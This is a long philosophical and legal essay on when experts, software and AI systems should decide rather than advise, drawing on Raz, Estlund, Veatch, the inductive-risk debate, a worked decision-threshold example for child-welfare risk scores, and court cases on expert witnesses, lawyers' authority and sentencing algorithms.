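Brennan and Estlund agree that a verdict binds only if the procedure is reasonably competent. They disagree about whether anyone can identify incompetent voters in a way that other people have to accept. A judge can see that a juror is asleep, but someone would have to choose the questions for a test of political knowledge, and a reasonable person who failed could object to the choice. John Stuart Mill, who wanted the better educated to have extra votes, conceded in a passage Estlund quotes that when two people disagree, "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two" is wiser. Brennan could answer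 that a few questions are neutral enough, such as which party is in government. That would exclude some very ignorant voters, but passing would be weak evidence that a voter was competent to judge a tax bill.

Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* uses Raz's own ideas against epistocracy. An expert's directives have to make up for some difficulty a citizen would have in acting well alone, and they don't help him if he finds it just as hard to work out reliably what they require. Citizens who do have reason to follow experts will often have reason to follow different ones, so no expert has authority over the whole country. The argument depends on conjectures about what citizens in a divided society can know, and it would fail in a society where everyone could identify the same reliable experts.

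Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, denies that Estlund has blocked every argument for rule by the knowledgeable. He adds his own modest argument against such rule, that the available options may depend on who is choosing. For example, landowners might give up a strip of land for a scheme they had voted on, but fight the same scheme in court if a panel of experts imposed it. The voters could then pick their second-best option and still do better than the experts.

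### A pilot, a patient and a town

An airliner loses an engine and the pilot diverts to the nearest airport. One passenger wants to continue so he won't miss his sister's wedding. Almost everyone, including all the philosophers above, thinks the pilot should decide. The passengers want to survive, the pilot knows better than they do how to land safely, and nobody has time for a discussion, so Raz's thesis applies easily. Estlund can point out that the passengers agreed to fly under the pilot's command. He also explores the idea that some conditions nullify a refusal to consent, much as a threat nullifies consent. A passenger who refused to obey the pilot during an emergency would endanger everyone else, so his refusal arguably wouldn't free him from the duty to obey.

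Suppose a more experienced captain is on board as a passenger. If knowing more gave a right to decide, she could take command. It is better for her to advise and the pilot to decide, because the crew need to know whose orders to follow and can't check her record in 90 seconds. Airlines hire trained pilots for their expertise, but expertise doesn't determine who commands this flight. The pilot may also face a choice that flying skill can't settle, such as whether to fly over a crowded city to reach a longer runway. He makes that choice because someone must make it immediately, although a regulator could have decided in advance how much risk he may impose on people below.

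In the next case, an adult who is losing blood refuses a transfusion on religious grounds. Her doctor tells her, correctly, that she has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with the blood and a 10 per cent chance without it. She understands and still refuses. Veatch's distinction fits this case well, because the doctor is an expert on her chances but has no special knowledge of whether she should break with her faith to improve them. Estlund's doctor would lack the consent that his right to operate mainly depends on. Brennan's argument doesn't support overriding her either, because it concerns power over other people and she is deciding about herself.

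This case is harder for Raz. If the patient's religious belief is false, she might conform better to her reasons by obeying the doctor, and only the condition about deciding for oneself prevents him from having authority over her. That condition is plausible for a decision about one's own body and faith, and the law of consent to treatment is mostly consistent with it. A refusal based on a factual error is different. If she refuses because she thinks transfusions kill half of the people who receive them, the doctor knows something that bears directly on her decision, so he has a duty to correct her. If she then understands the true figure and still refuses, the decision remains hers.

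The third case is a town that owns a strip of land and can use it for a road or a park. An engineer forecasts that the road would save 8,000 commuters six minutes a day. The park would be within walking distance of 3,000 homes. Even if both numbers are right, they don't settle how many minutes of driving a park is worth. The engineer can rule out a bridge that would collapse, and the council would be reckless to outvote her on that. If she adds that the town should therefore build the road, she is generalising her expertise in the way Veatch described.

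Raz's thesis also gives her less authority here than on the aeroplane, because the residents' reasons differ. A commuter might do well by following her, but a parent with no car might not. Scott Hershovitz argues more generally in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that the thesis is the wrong test of whether a democratic authority is legitimate. Residents who got the park they wanted could still complain that nobody had asked them, and that complaint is hard to express as a failure to conform to their reasons.

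Brennan's argument is stronger for a town vote than for a patient's choice of treatment. A resident who votes for the £10 million road because he thinks it is free imposes his mistake on his neighbours. But the council can print the cost on the ballot paper, which is a smaller step than taking away his vote.

### When the better-informed party is an AI system

Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, draws much the same line for AI as Veatch drew for doctors. He says anyone would choose an AI system that was demonstrably better than people at diagnosing cancer from a test result, but he expects value judgements, such as what immigration policy a country should have, to remain with humans. One reader commented that once a society decides how to combine its members' values, there is probably a best answer, and AI might find it more easily. That may be true, but deciding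 how to combine those values is itself a major value judgement.

AI could partly narrow Veatch's gap, because a patient's values are facts about her. A system with access to her letters might predict better than her doctor whether she would accept a transfusion. This would be useful if she were unconscious, but if she is awake, a correct prediction doesn't replace asking her, for the same reason that a perfect opinion poll wouldn't replace an election.

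The normal justification thesis does not require the authority to be human. A landing system with a better record than pilots in the same emergencies could satisfy it, although real emergencies are rare and most of the evidence would have to come from simulators. Raz's other requirements are harder for some systems to meet. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and law-making, lists two practical conditions that Raz sets for even claiming legitimate authority. The claimant must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to identify them without weighing the underlying reasons again. A chatbot that answers the same question differently from one day to the next seems to fail the second condition, because the user must return to those reasons to choose between the answers. The paper also holds that authority in law always depends on a norm that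 confers the power, so no system acquires it just by becoming more accurate.

People also need some way to tell that following the system helps them. Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) discusses accurate medical tools whose workings nobody can explain. He thinks patients can tolerate the opacity because researchers can measure the tools' accuracy in trials, and because patients trust the people who use the tools and share with them the aim of recovery. These features are often missing when organisations use AI to exercise power over people. OQ could not check SCHUFA's score, and a bank that wants to avoid losses may be content to refuse some safe borrowers. Lazar also denies that a good decision is enough, because the wrong body may have made it, or the right body may have used an improper procedure. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection,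 which is close to Estlund's.

Rost considers a much larger gap in ability, between citizens and a hypothetical superintelligent system with governing powers. He argues that theories of legitimate government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Raz assumes that people can assess an authority's record. Theories that require public justification, including Estlund's, assume that citizens can follow the reasons they are given. Philip Pettit's theory of freedom requires that citizens can control whoever has power over them, even a benevolent ruler. Rost tests the hypothetical system against six requirements and finds that it fails four for structural reasons. He thinks that better institutions might fix two of these failures, but that the other two, on public justification and control, need new theory.

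These results depend on a demanding test. An institution fails if it misses any one of the six requirements, and Rost admits that existing institutions such as central banks don't satisfy all six perfectly. His point about Raz also seems too broad. A patient doesn't need to understand a diagnostic system to see whether the tumours it reported were there. The gap in ability is more serious when results take decades to appear, or when people disagree about what would count as a good result, as they would with immigration policy.

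AI complicates Brennan's argument because it could raise the standard of competence. His tenet takes power from the incompetent without giving it to the most competent, so a doctor doesn't lose her position merely because software outperforms her. But if a system reliably found cancers that most radiologists missed, a radiologist who ignored it might come to count as incompetent, and the tenet would then apply to her. The same could happen to voters or ministers, which is presumably why Rost describes rule by a superintelligent system as the epistocratic argument taken to its logical extreme.

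These arguments all allow for an AI system that is accurate, checkable and properly authorised. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, objects to some uses of such a system even if human experts would agree with every decision it made. She thinks someone facing life in prison, or the denial of cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for that particular life. She argues that handing the decision to AI denies them this respect and weakens a judge's capacity for moral judgement. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public deliberation should determine which.

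Her argument identifies a loss that the others miss, but she doesn't say how much accuracy it would be worth giving up to avoid it. This is hardest to settle when the system is more accurate than the judge. An innocent defendant whom the system would have acquitted gains little from being convicted by a thoughtful human. Many human decisions also lack the quality she wants to protect, since a magistrate who sentences someone every four minutes doesn't bear much moral weight either.

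## Separating the estimate from the value judgement

If a cardiologist knows a patient's chances but has no special skill in weighing them, as Veatch argued, the obvious arrangement is to split the job. Experts supply the facts, including how likely each outcome is, and whoever has the right to decide supplies the values. British television viewers saw this arrangement during the coronavirus pandemic. Thonemann (2020) describes the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announcing action on the lockdown while Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer, reported that each infected person was infecting between 0.5 and 0.9 others and stressed the uncertainty.

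Philosophers call the principle behind this the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in justifying a scientific finding. Betz (2013) argues for it in *In defence of the value free ideal* on the grounds that, if findings have moral assumptions built in, a handful of experts will be choosing goals that elected institutions ought to choose. The best-known objection, from 1953, is that experts can't keep to the ideal even if they try.

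### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Scientists obviously have values, and they use them in choosing which problems to study. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought this proved little, because a defender of the ideal can say that such choices come before the science starts. He looked for a value judgement inside the science and argued as follows:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
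2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means judging that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

A chemist should be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, while a factory inspector can accept on much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. If Rudner's premises are right, both make a value judgement as part of their technical work.

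Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied the first premise, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine. The result may be reassuring enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis "this batch contains no active virus" doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. A single decision to accept or reject it therefore can't suit both the physician and the vet. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report a probability instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. The physician and the vet can then each decide based on what is at stake for their own patients.

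Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so the report still involves a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation.

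Rudner's answer seems to prove less than he wanted. Reporting 0.30 when the evidence supports 0.32 does no harm unless someone would act differently on the two numbers. Whether they would act differently depends on the decider's threshold. Jeffrey's rule that a rational decider takes the option with the greater expected value is enough to work out where that threshold should be.

### Deriving the threshold

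Suppose a child-welfare agency has software that estimates, for each family reported to it, the probability *p* that a child is in serious danger. The agency either sends a social worker or doesn't, and it can make two kinds of mistake:

- C_FP is the cost of a false positive, which here is a visit to a family where no child is in danger. It includes the family's distress and the social worker's wasted day.
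- C_FN is the cost of a false negative, which here is failing to visit a child who is in danger.

Each is the extra cost compared with making the right choice for the same family.

A visit is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Staying away is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. The agency should visit when staying away has the higher expected cost:

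*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. The agency has to say how many needless visits would be as bad as one missed case, but it doesn't have to put a price on a missed case. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless visit, it is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

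In an invented set of 100 families, the software's estimates are accurate in the sense that 30 per cent of the families it gives a 30 per cent risk have a child in danger.

| Estimated probability of danger | Families | Families with a child in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 7 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 |
| 2.5% | 40 | 1 |

The number of visits depends on how the agency compares the two mistakes.

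| A missed case is | Threshold | Visits | Needless visits | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as bad as a needless visit | 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 times as bad | 0.2 | 30 | 17 | 4 |
| 19 times as bad | 0.05 | 60 | 44 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 triples the visits, although the model and the families are the same. The 20 extra visits reach 6 families with a child in danger and disturb 14 others, a little over two needless visits for each case found. Someone who thinks a missed case is four times as bad as a needless visit should accept that trade, and someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should refuse it, even if they agree about every number in the first table.

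In a real agency, a needless visit may do more damage to a family that has already had three, so a single ratio won't suit every case. And if the agency has only enough staff for 15 visits, its budget sets the threshold, regardless of how anyone weighs the harms.

### Who sets the threshold

Suppose the supplier delivers the software with a warning light that comes on at 0.5, and the agency sees nothing else. Social workers get ten alerts. They are free to visit other families, but they can't tell the 20 families at 30 per cent from the 40 at 2.5 per cent. By choosing 0.5, the supplier has treated a missed case as no worse than a needless visit, perhaps without thinking about it. If the software showed percentages, the agency could make that judgement itself. A yes/no output therefore moves more authority to the adviser than a probability does. In the SCHUFA case, the credit agency supplied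 a score and the bank chose the cut-off, so each made part of the decision.

British police chiefs had to choose a threshold for face recognition. Trained operators in every force use the software to search the Police National Database, according to the Home Office. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from a government-commissioned review that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold to a level that significantly reduced the bias. It reversed the change the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent, according to DESIblitz, which cites the Guardian.

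A match score measures how alike two faces look, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly, but the chiefs were making the same kind of choice when they weighed leads against wrong matches. Accuracy figures were useful for that choice but weren't enough to settle it. Biometric Update reports that the software finds the right person in more than 99 per cent of searches at the setting the police use, provided that person is in the database. That figure excludes searches for people who aren't in the database, where every match is wrong.

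According to DIGIT, the government replied in part that someone must visually assess every potential match. That check may catch a wrong match, but it can't recover a correct one that a higher threshold has excluded, because the officer never sees it.

### Value judgements inside the estimate

Jeffrey's division of labour works only if the expert can reach a probability without weighing the consequences of error. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that experts often can't. She finds that every stage of a study carries *inductive risk*, the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

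Her example is dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats in 1978, and regulators relied on it heavily. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and reported different numbers of tumours each time. At the paper industry's request, a contractor had assembled the seven pathologists for the 1990 review. They couldn't agree, so they settled the matter by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result.

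A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will tend to understate the danger, which may harm the public, while one who calls them all cancerous will tend to overstate it, at industry's expense. The usual safeguard is to hide which dose group each slide came from. It didn't fully work here, because the two higher doses also caused liver damage that the pathologists could recognise under the microscope.

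The toxicologists then had to decide whether there was a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. The study couldn't settle this, because 50 rats at each dose were too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred animals. Countries that assumed a safe dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't, such as the United States. If the American assumption is right and risk rises in proportion to dose, a limit 100 times higher raises the lifetime cancer risk from one in a million to one in 10,000. A minister who openly proposed that increase in risk would have to defend it, but a choice between two dose models looks technical.

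More data would reduce both kinds of error, but Douglas cites roughly $3 million as the cost of a study of 200 rats. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, likewise hold that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

The child-welfare software would raise the same difficulty. Its designers must decide which past cases count as "serious danger". They might use cases in which a court removed the child, or every case in which a doctor recorded an injury. That choice could change all 100 estimates, and an agency that receives "30 per cent" can't tell from the figure which definition the designers used.

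Betz replies that experts don't have to pick one answer. The pathologists could have reported a range of tumour counts, and the toxicologists could have given results for both dose models. In a later book, which Betz quotes, Douglas objects that someone still has to judge whether the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this is a moral judgement. Betz's answer is to keep hedging until the statement is as secure as facts that everyone takes for granted, such as that coal burns. He points to the guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Under this guidance, authors give a probability distribution where the evidence is good. As the evidence weakens, they give a range, then an order of magnitude, and finally say only that the process is poorly understood.

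Betz is right that enough hedging removes almost any risk of error, but it can also make the advice useless. "It is possible that a child here is in danger" is true of all 100 families and doesn't help the agency choose among them. A range is useful when all of it lies on one side of the decider's threshold. Whitty's range did, because an epidemic shrinks whenever each infected person infects, on average, fewer than one other. An agency with a threshold of 20 per cent can act on "between 25 and 40 per cent", but an agency with a threshold of 30 per cent can't. Betz would leave that second agency to decide how much risk to tolerate. It may well ask the expert for a best guess instead, and the expert would then face Douglas's problem again.

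Experts also have to express their findings in terms the decider can use. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, maintains that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for policy advisers, arguing partly from how they must communicate. If the agency's form has boxes for low, medium and high risk, an adviser whose range covers two boxes has to tick one, and the sensible choice depends on which mistake would be worse.

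Stamenkovic (2023) argues in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’* that scientists should minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, without expecting to exclude it. This middle position seems the most defensible, and Betz's view is close to it, since he describes the value-free ideal as something to approach.

### Choosing what the decider sees

Advisers can also decide a great deal by selecting the options. Chief Talent Officer, a publication for personnel executives, describes a job with 600 applicants. Screening software ranks them and rejects the 450 it rates as weak. The hiring manager reads the remaining 150 applications, interviews eight people and offers one of them the job. Although she chooses who gets the offer, the software makes 450 of the 599 rejections.

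How often she follows the ranking among the applicants she sees doesn't measure the software's influence. She could ignore the ranking and hire the person in 149th place, and the software would still have removed the 450 applicants she never saw. To measure that influence, the firm could return a random 100 of the 450 to her queue, unmarked. If she interviewed none of them, the software would probably be removing few people she wanted, although there could still be about a dozen among the 450.

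According to Chief Talent Officer, firms often reach this point without choosing it. The software first summarises CVs and later ranks them. Then, because there are too many applications to read, someone sets a cut-off so that recruiters see only the top quarter. Eventually the cut-off triggers automatic rejection emails. Whether an applicant passes depends on who else applied that week, and the cut-off isn't based on comparing how harmful different mistakes would be.

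In a 2022 survey by SHRM, an American human resources association, 64 per cent said their tools automatically filter out unqualified applicants. Among organisations using such tools, 19 per cent said they had overlooked or excluded qualified people. The true share may be higher, since a firm that never looks at the applicants removed is unlikely to discover a mistake.

The ranking also depends on someone's definition of a good employee. In the preprint *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) imagines a recruiter whose software uses the firm's past hiring records to predict "high performers". She can override it at any time, and the firm can name her as the person responsible, but she has never considered what "high performer" ought to mean. Walton concludes that nobody answerably authored the decision. That may be too strong, because someone at the firm or its supplier chose the label,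 although it wasn't the recruiter, who will have to answer for the hires.

### What the remedies fail to fix

Reporting probabilities returns the choice of threshold to the decider, but it leaves the choices that Douglas describes inside the estimate. The practice can also be hard to sustain. A social worker with 100 percentages to review in one afternoon will want a cut-off, and if each social worker sets her own, families with the same estimate will be treated differently. The agency will probably then choose one threshold and build it into the software. That is reasonable if the people who set policy make the choice, and less reasonable if a technician makes it while configuring the software.

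As another remedy, Carrier (2021) recommends in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* that advisers work out a range of policy packages, each serving different social goals. This helps a minister whose goals differ from her advisers', but the advisers still choose what goes on the list. An official who favours one scheme can present it between one that costs too much and another that plainly won't work. A longer list wouldn't have solved the hiring manager's problem, as she already had 150 candidates. She needed a way to search the other 450, and Chief Talent Officer suggests asking suppliers whether their software allows this.

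Carrier also wants advisers to identify values as separate premises without endorsing them, and Betz recommends statements of the form "if you accept these error rates, then we find this". Stating assumptions would have worked well for the choice between dose models, where one assumption had an enormous effect. It works less well when there are many assumptions, because an estimate that depends on ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible versions, and someone must select the few that the decider will read. Advisers also can't state assumptions they haven't noticed, and a pathologist who leans slightly towards "harmless" on borderline slides may not know it.

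Openness doesn't end disagreement between experts either. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) argues that a party with money and connections can nearly always find a credentialed expert to make a reasonable technical case for the interpretation it prefers. The decider consulted experts because she couldn't answer the question herself, and she then has to choose between their answers.

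Letting the decider set how bad each kind of error is comes closest to the aim of the standard proposal, but deciders may be unwilling to do it. A minister who announces that one missed child is as bad as four needless visits can expect newspapers to quote the statement, so choosing a convenient number of visits and never mentioning a ratio is safer. The police chiefs' reversal looks somewhat like this, since the complaint that prompted it was about the number of leads.

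The decider may also not be the one harmed by either kind of error. Families and children are harmed by needless visits and missed cases, while the agency mostly worries about its staff and its reputation. One missed case that reaches the press may damage an agency far more than 50 needless visits that go unreported, so its ratio could differ considerably from the one families would choose. Before setting the ratio, the agency could ask parents who have had a needless visit and adults whom an agency failed to protect as children. Their answers would probably conflict, and the agency would still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

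## How law divides the roles of expert, lawyer, client and judge

Judges and juries often have to rule on matters they don't understand, such as whether an anaesthetist used a drug safely. How much authority the law gives an expert depends on the expert's role. An expert witness informs the court, which then decides. A lawyer advises the client on some questions and decides others on the client's behalf. The parties to a contract can agree to be bound by an expert's finding, as the house buyer and seller did with their surveyor.

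### Experts who inform a court

In US federal courts, a judge decides which experts a jury may hear. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Judge Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule-makers added the "more likely than not" standard to the text in 2023 because many courts had been leaving juries to weigh doubts about reliability. Jurors who can't follow a toxicologist's method are unlikely to notice if it is unsound, but a judge with no training in toxicology may not do much better.

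Rule 704 limits what an expert may say about the question the jury must answer. Older American cases barred experts from giving an opinion on this "ultimate issue". Since 1975, Rule 704(a) has allowed such opinions, but not those that merely tell the jury what result to reach. The Expert Institute's *Rule 704 of the Federal Rules of Evidence* gives the drafters' example. A lawyer may not ask an expert "Did T have capacity to make a will?", but may ask whether T understood what he owned and who would naturally inherit it, and could form a rational plan for dividing it. The second question spells out the legal definition of capacity, while an expert answering the first might use a different one.

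Congress made an exception in 1984, two years after a jury found John Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity for shooting President Reagan. Under Rule 704(b), an expert in a criminal case may not say whether the defendant had a mental state that is an element of the crime or of a defence. A psychiatrist can testify that a defendant has schizophrenia and believed his neighbour was a spy, but not that he was unable to appreciate that shooting the neighbour was wrong. The American Psychiatric Association had argued that psychiatrists are experts in medicine and have to go beyond it when a lawyer demands a yes or no answer to a legal question. Veatch had similarly complained about doctors who exceed their expertise.

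This line is hard to maintain in practice. *Deceptions to the Rule on Ultimate Issue Testimony* recounts an exchange about a mother who kills her child believing she is killing the devil. The psychiatrist Seymour Halleck said his job would be to report that she had truly mistaken her victim's identity. Senator Arlen Specter asked whether that would mean she didn't intend to kill her child. If jurors believe the psychiatrist's report, they have little left to decide, even though he never mentioned intent. In a law review article, Reilly argues that Rule 704(b) revives many of the problems that led rule-makers to abolish the old ban. Pennsylvania's courts adopted 704(a) but not 704(b), which the Pennsylvania Code describes as inconsistent with state law.

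The US Supreme Court read the exception narrowly in *Diaz v. United States* (2024). Diaz was driving a car with methamphetamine hidden in it and said she didn't know it was there. According to Expert Witness Profiler, prosecutors planned to have a federal agent testify that traffickers generally don't entrust large quantities of drugs to people who don't know about them. The Court allowed the agent's testimony because it was about couriers in general and not about Diaz. Bracewell (2025) reports that Justice Jackson pointed out that defendants can also call experts to say that people in a particular group probably lack the guilty state of mind.

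If an expert said that 95 per cent of couriers know what they are carrying, and the jury heard nothing else about Diaz, the natural estimate of the chance that she knew would also be 95 per cent. The ruling therefore leaves the jury a real decision only if jurors also hear evidence specific to her.

### Taking part before the expert reports

In France the court usually appoints the expert, whom the Code of Civil Procedure calls a technician. The technician's findings and conclusions do not bind the judge and must never include a legal assessment. Administrative courts, which hear claims against public hospitals, follow a separate code, but an expert's findings don't bind them either. These rules give judges formal authority, but they don't help a judge who knows too little about the subject to disagree with the expert.

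Jocelyne Mantovanelli, aged 20, went into a clinic in Nancy in 1981 with an infected thumb. Over the next fourteen months she had repeated operations and eleven general anaesthetics, each of which included the drug halothane. She developed jaundice and died of hepatitis. Her parents sued the public hospital, arguing that repeated use of halothane was dangerous and that the last two doses had come too close together.

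The administrative court appointed a professor to report on, among other things, whether the hospital had used halothane according to accepted practice. French law required him to give the parties at least four days' notice of each step. He interviewed five hospital employees, including the anaesthetist and the surgeon who had performed the last operation, without telling the parents the dates. He concluded that the hospital had used halothane properly and that a rare personal reaction must have killed their daughter. The court agreed that he had broken the notice rule but dismissed the claim because the parents had not disputed the facts in his report.

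In *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights held by five votes to four that the parents had not had a fair hearing. The expert had answered the same question that the French court had to decide, in a field its judges did not know, so his report was likely to have "a preponderant influence" on their view of the facts. The French courts had also refused to order a new report, so the parents could have commented effectively only before he filed the first one. It would have been practical for them to attend his interviews and question five people who worked for the other side.

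Three dissenting judges replied that the parents had more than three years to answer the report, if necessary with their own medical expert. A fourth thought the French judges were capable of assessing it themselves. The point about time is serious, since the parents never said which findings were wrong. But the findings reproduced in the judgment don't mention the interval between the last two doses, which was central to the parents' case. The parents could have asked the anaesthetist about it, while an expert they hired later would have had only the written record.

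The judgment gives no general right to attend an expert's interviews. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation in *Bernard v. France*, where the disputed statements were only one part of the evidence before the jury. The right to take part depends on how much the report is likely to influence the court. This test is functional, like the one in the SCHUFA case, but it has a different consequence. The expert's report remains advice, and the parties gain a right to take part at the stage when the outcome is probably being settled.

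### What a lawyer decides for a client

A lawyer also knows more than the person she advises, but unlike an expert witness, she makes some of the decisions herself. Under Model Rule 1.2, the American Bar Association's template for the states, the client decides the objectives of the case, and the lawyer must consult him about the means. The client alone decides whether to settle. In a criminal case, he also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

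Lawyers normally choose the tactics, such as which objections to raise. Some of these choices are made in seconds, so a lawyer in court is rather like the pilot. According to the commentary on the rule, lawyers usually defer to clients on questions of cost and harm to third parties, because a client can care about the means as well as the result.

*McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) concerned whether the lawyer or the client decides to admit guilt at trial. Prosecutors charged Robert McCoy with murdering three members of his estranged wife's family and sought the death penalty. The evidence was strong, and his lawyer, Larry English, thought the best chance of saving McCoy's life was to admit the killings and ask for mercy. McCoy insisted that he was innocent and tried to dismiss English. English told the jury that McCoy had killed the three victims, and the jury sentenced McCoy to death.

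The US Supreme Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that maintaining one's innocence is an objective of the defence, so the choice belonged to McCoy. He might have wanted above all to avoid the disgrace of admitting to killing his family, or he might have preferred a small chance of acquittal to life in prison. English knew more than McCoy about the odds but, like the doctor whose patient refused a transfusion, he had no special knowledge of whether the risk was worth taking.

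Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, argued that English had not conceded guilt of first-degree murder, because he admitted that McCoy had killed the victims but disputed that McCoy had the necessary intent. Alito regarded the choice of which element to contest as tactical. The disagreement shows how hard it can be to tell an objective from a means. For example, a defendant who wants an acquittal may care just as much that his sister is not cross-examined.

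The classification affects what a client must prove when challenging the outcome. McCoy got a new trial without having to show that the jury would have decided differently. A client who complains only about poor tactics must show, under *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), that his lawyer's work was unreasonable and that the result would, with reasonable probability, have been different without the errors.

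Using AI doesn't change who makes these decisions. The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI says lawyers remain responsible for their work and should consult clients when a system's output will influence a significant decision. If software estimates a 40 per cent chance of winning and the lawyer recommends settling, the client should know where the figure came from. He can then ask what it is based on, get another opinion or refuse to settle.

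### When parties agree to accept an expert's finding

In expert determination, the parties to a contract appoint an expert to settle a question and agree to accept the answer. Jones (1996), in *Is Expert Determination a 'Final and Binding' Alternative?*, attributes its growing use largely to the cost and slowness of litigation and arbitration. Arbitration also produces a binding answer, but the arbitrator acts much more like a judge. The main differences in English law are as follows.

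| | Arbitration | Expert determination |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The arbitrator must let each side put its case | The expert can rely on her own knowledge and inquiries, unless the contract says otherwise |
| Legal basis | The parties' agreement and the Arbitration Act 1996 | The parties' contract |
| Main grounds for challenge | Lack of jurisdiction, serious irregularity and sometimes an error of law | Material departure from instructions, fraud, collusion or actual bias |
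| Liability for careless mistakes | None, unless the arbitrator acted in bad faith | The expert may be liable for negligence |

The leading case on challenges is *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services Limited plc*, reported in 1992. According to Estates Gazette, Sherwood bought another company under a contract that said an independent accountant, acting as an expert, would settle the amount of certain sales if the two sides' accountants couldn't agree. The independent accountants gave a figure without reasons, and one side tried to reopen it. The Court of Appeal held that the figure was binding because the parties had agreed to accept it with or without reasons and the independent accountants had done what the contract required.

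Lord Justice Dillon said that a court should first work out what the parties asked the expert to decide, and then what kind of mistake the expert made. If an accountant adds up the right sales incorrectly, the parties are bound by her figure. But if she adds up the sales of the wrong company, either party can reject her figure, even if her arithmetic is correct, because she hasn't answered the question they asked.

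As CMS's *Owen Pell Limited v Bindi (London) Limited* explains, a court can enforce an expert's determination even if it contains gross and obvious errors. The parties can make an exception for obvious errors, but they have to write it into their contract in advance. The contract can also let experts settle disputed questions of law, according to Estates Gazette.

Courts also apply the rule about instructions strictly. CMS Law-Now's *Shell UK Ltd and Others v Enterprise Oil plc* (1999) describes a case in which companies sharing an oil field had appointed an expert to recalculate their shares. He mapped the seabed with a different computer package than the contract required, and the judge held that his determination did not bind them. Tanfield Chambers' *Grim Determinations* says that unless the departure is very minor, the court need not ask whether it affected the result. An expert's answer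 can therefore bind the parties only if it was reached by the agreed method, whether or not it is right.

This rule is harsh, but two companies with lawyers can decide whether a quick, final answer is worth the risk that it is wrong. Neither the Mantovanellis nor OQ had agreed to accept anyone's finding.

### Risk scores in sentencing

In the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin, software took the role of the expert who informs the court. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, while he said he had driven it only afterwards. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and cited a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending by comparing them with groups of similar people. The report rated Loomis as high risk. The program's makers treated the calculation as a trade secret.

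In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's claim that the use of COMPAS in his sentencing had violated his right to due process. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* reports that the court relied on the fact that the sentencing judge had independent reasons for the sentence. Loomis could check the answers and records that went into his score, but he couldn't see how the program weighted them. OQ was in a similar position with SCHUFA.

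The court did limit how judges can use the scores. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, reports must warn judges that the method is secret, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as higher risk. Judges may use the scores when considering alternatives to prison or setting the terms of probation, but not to make a sentence longer or shorter.

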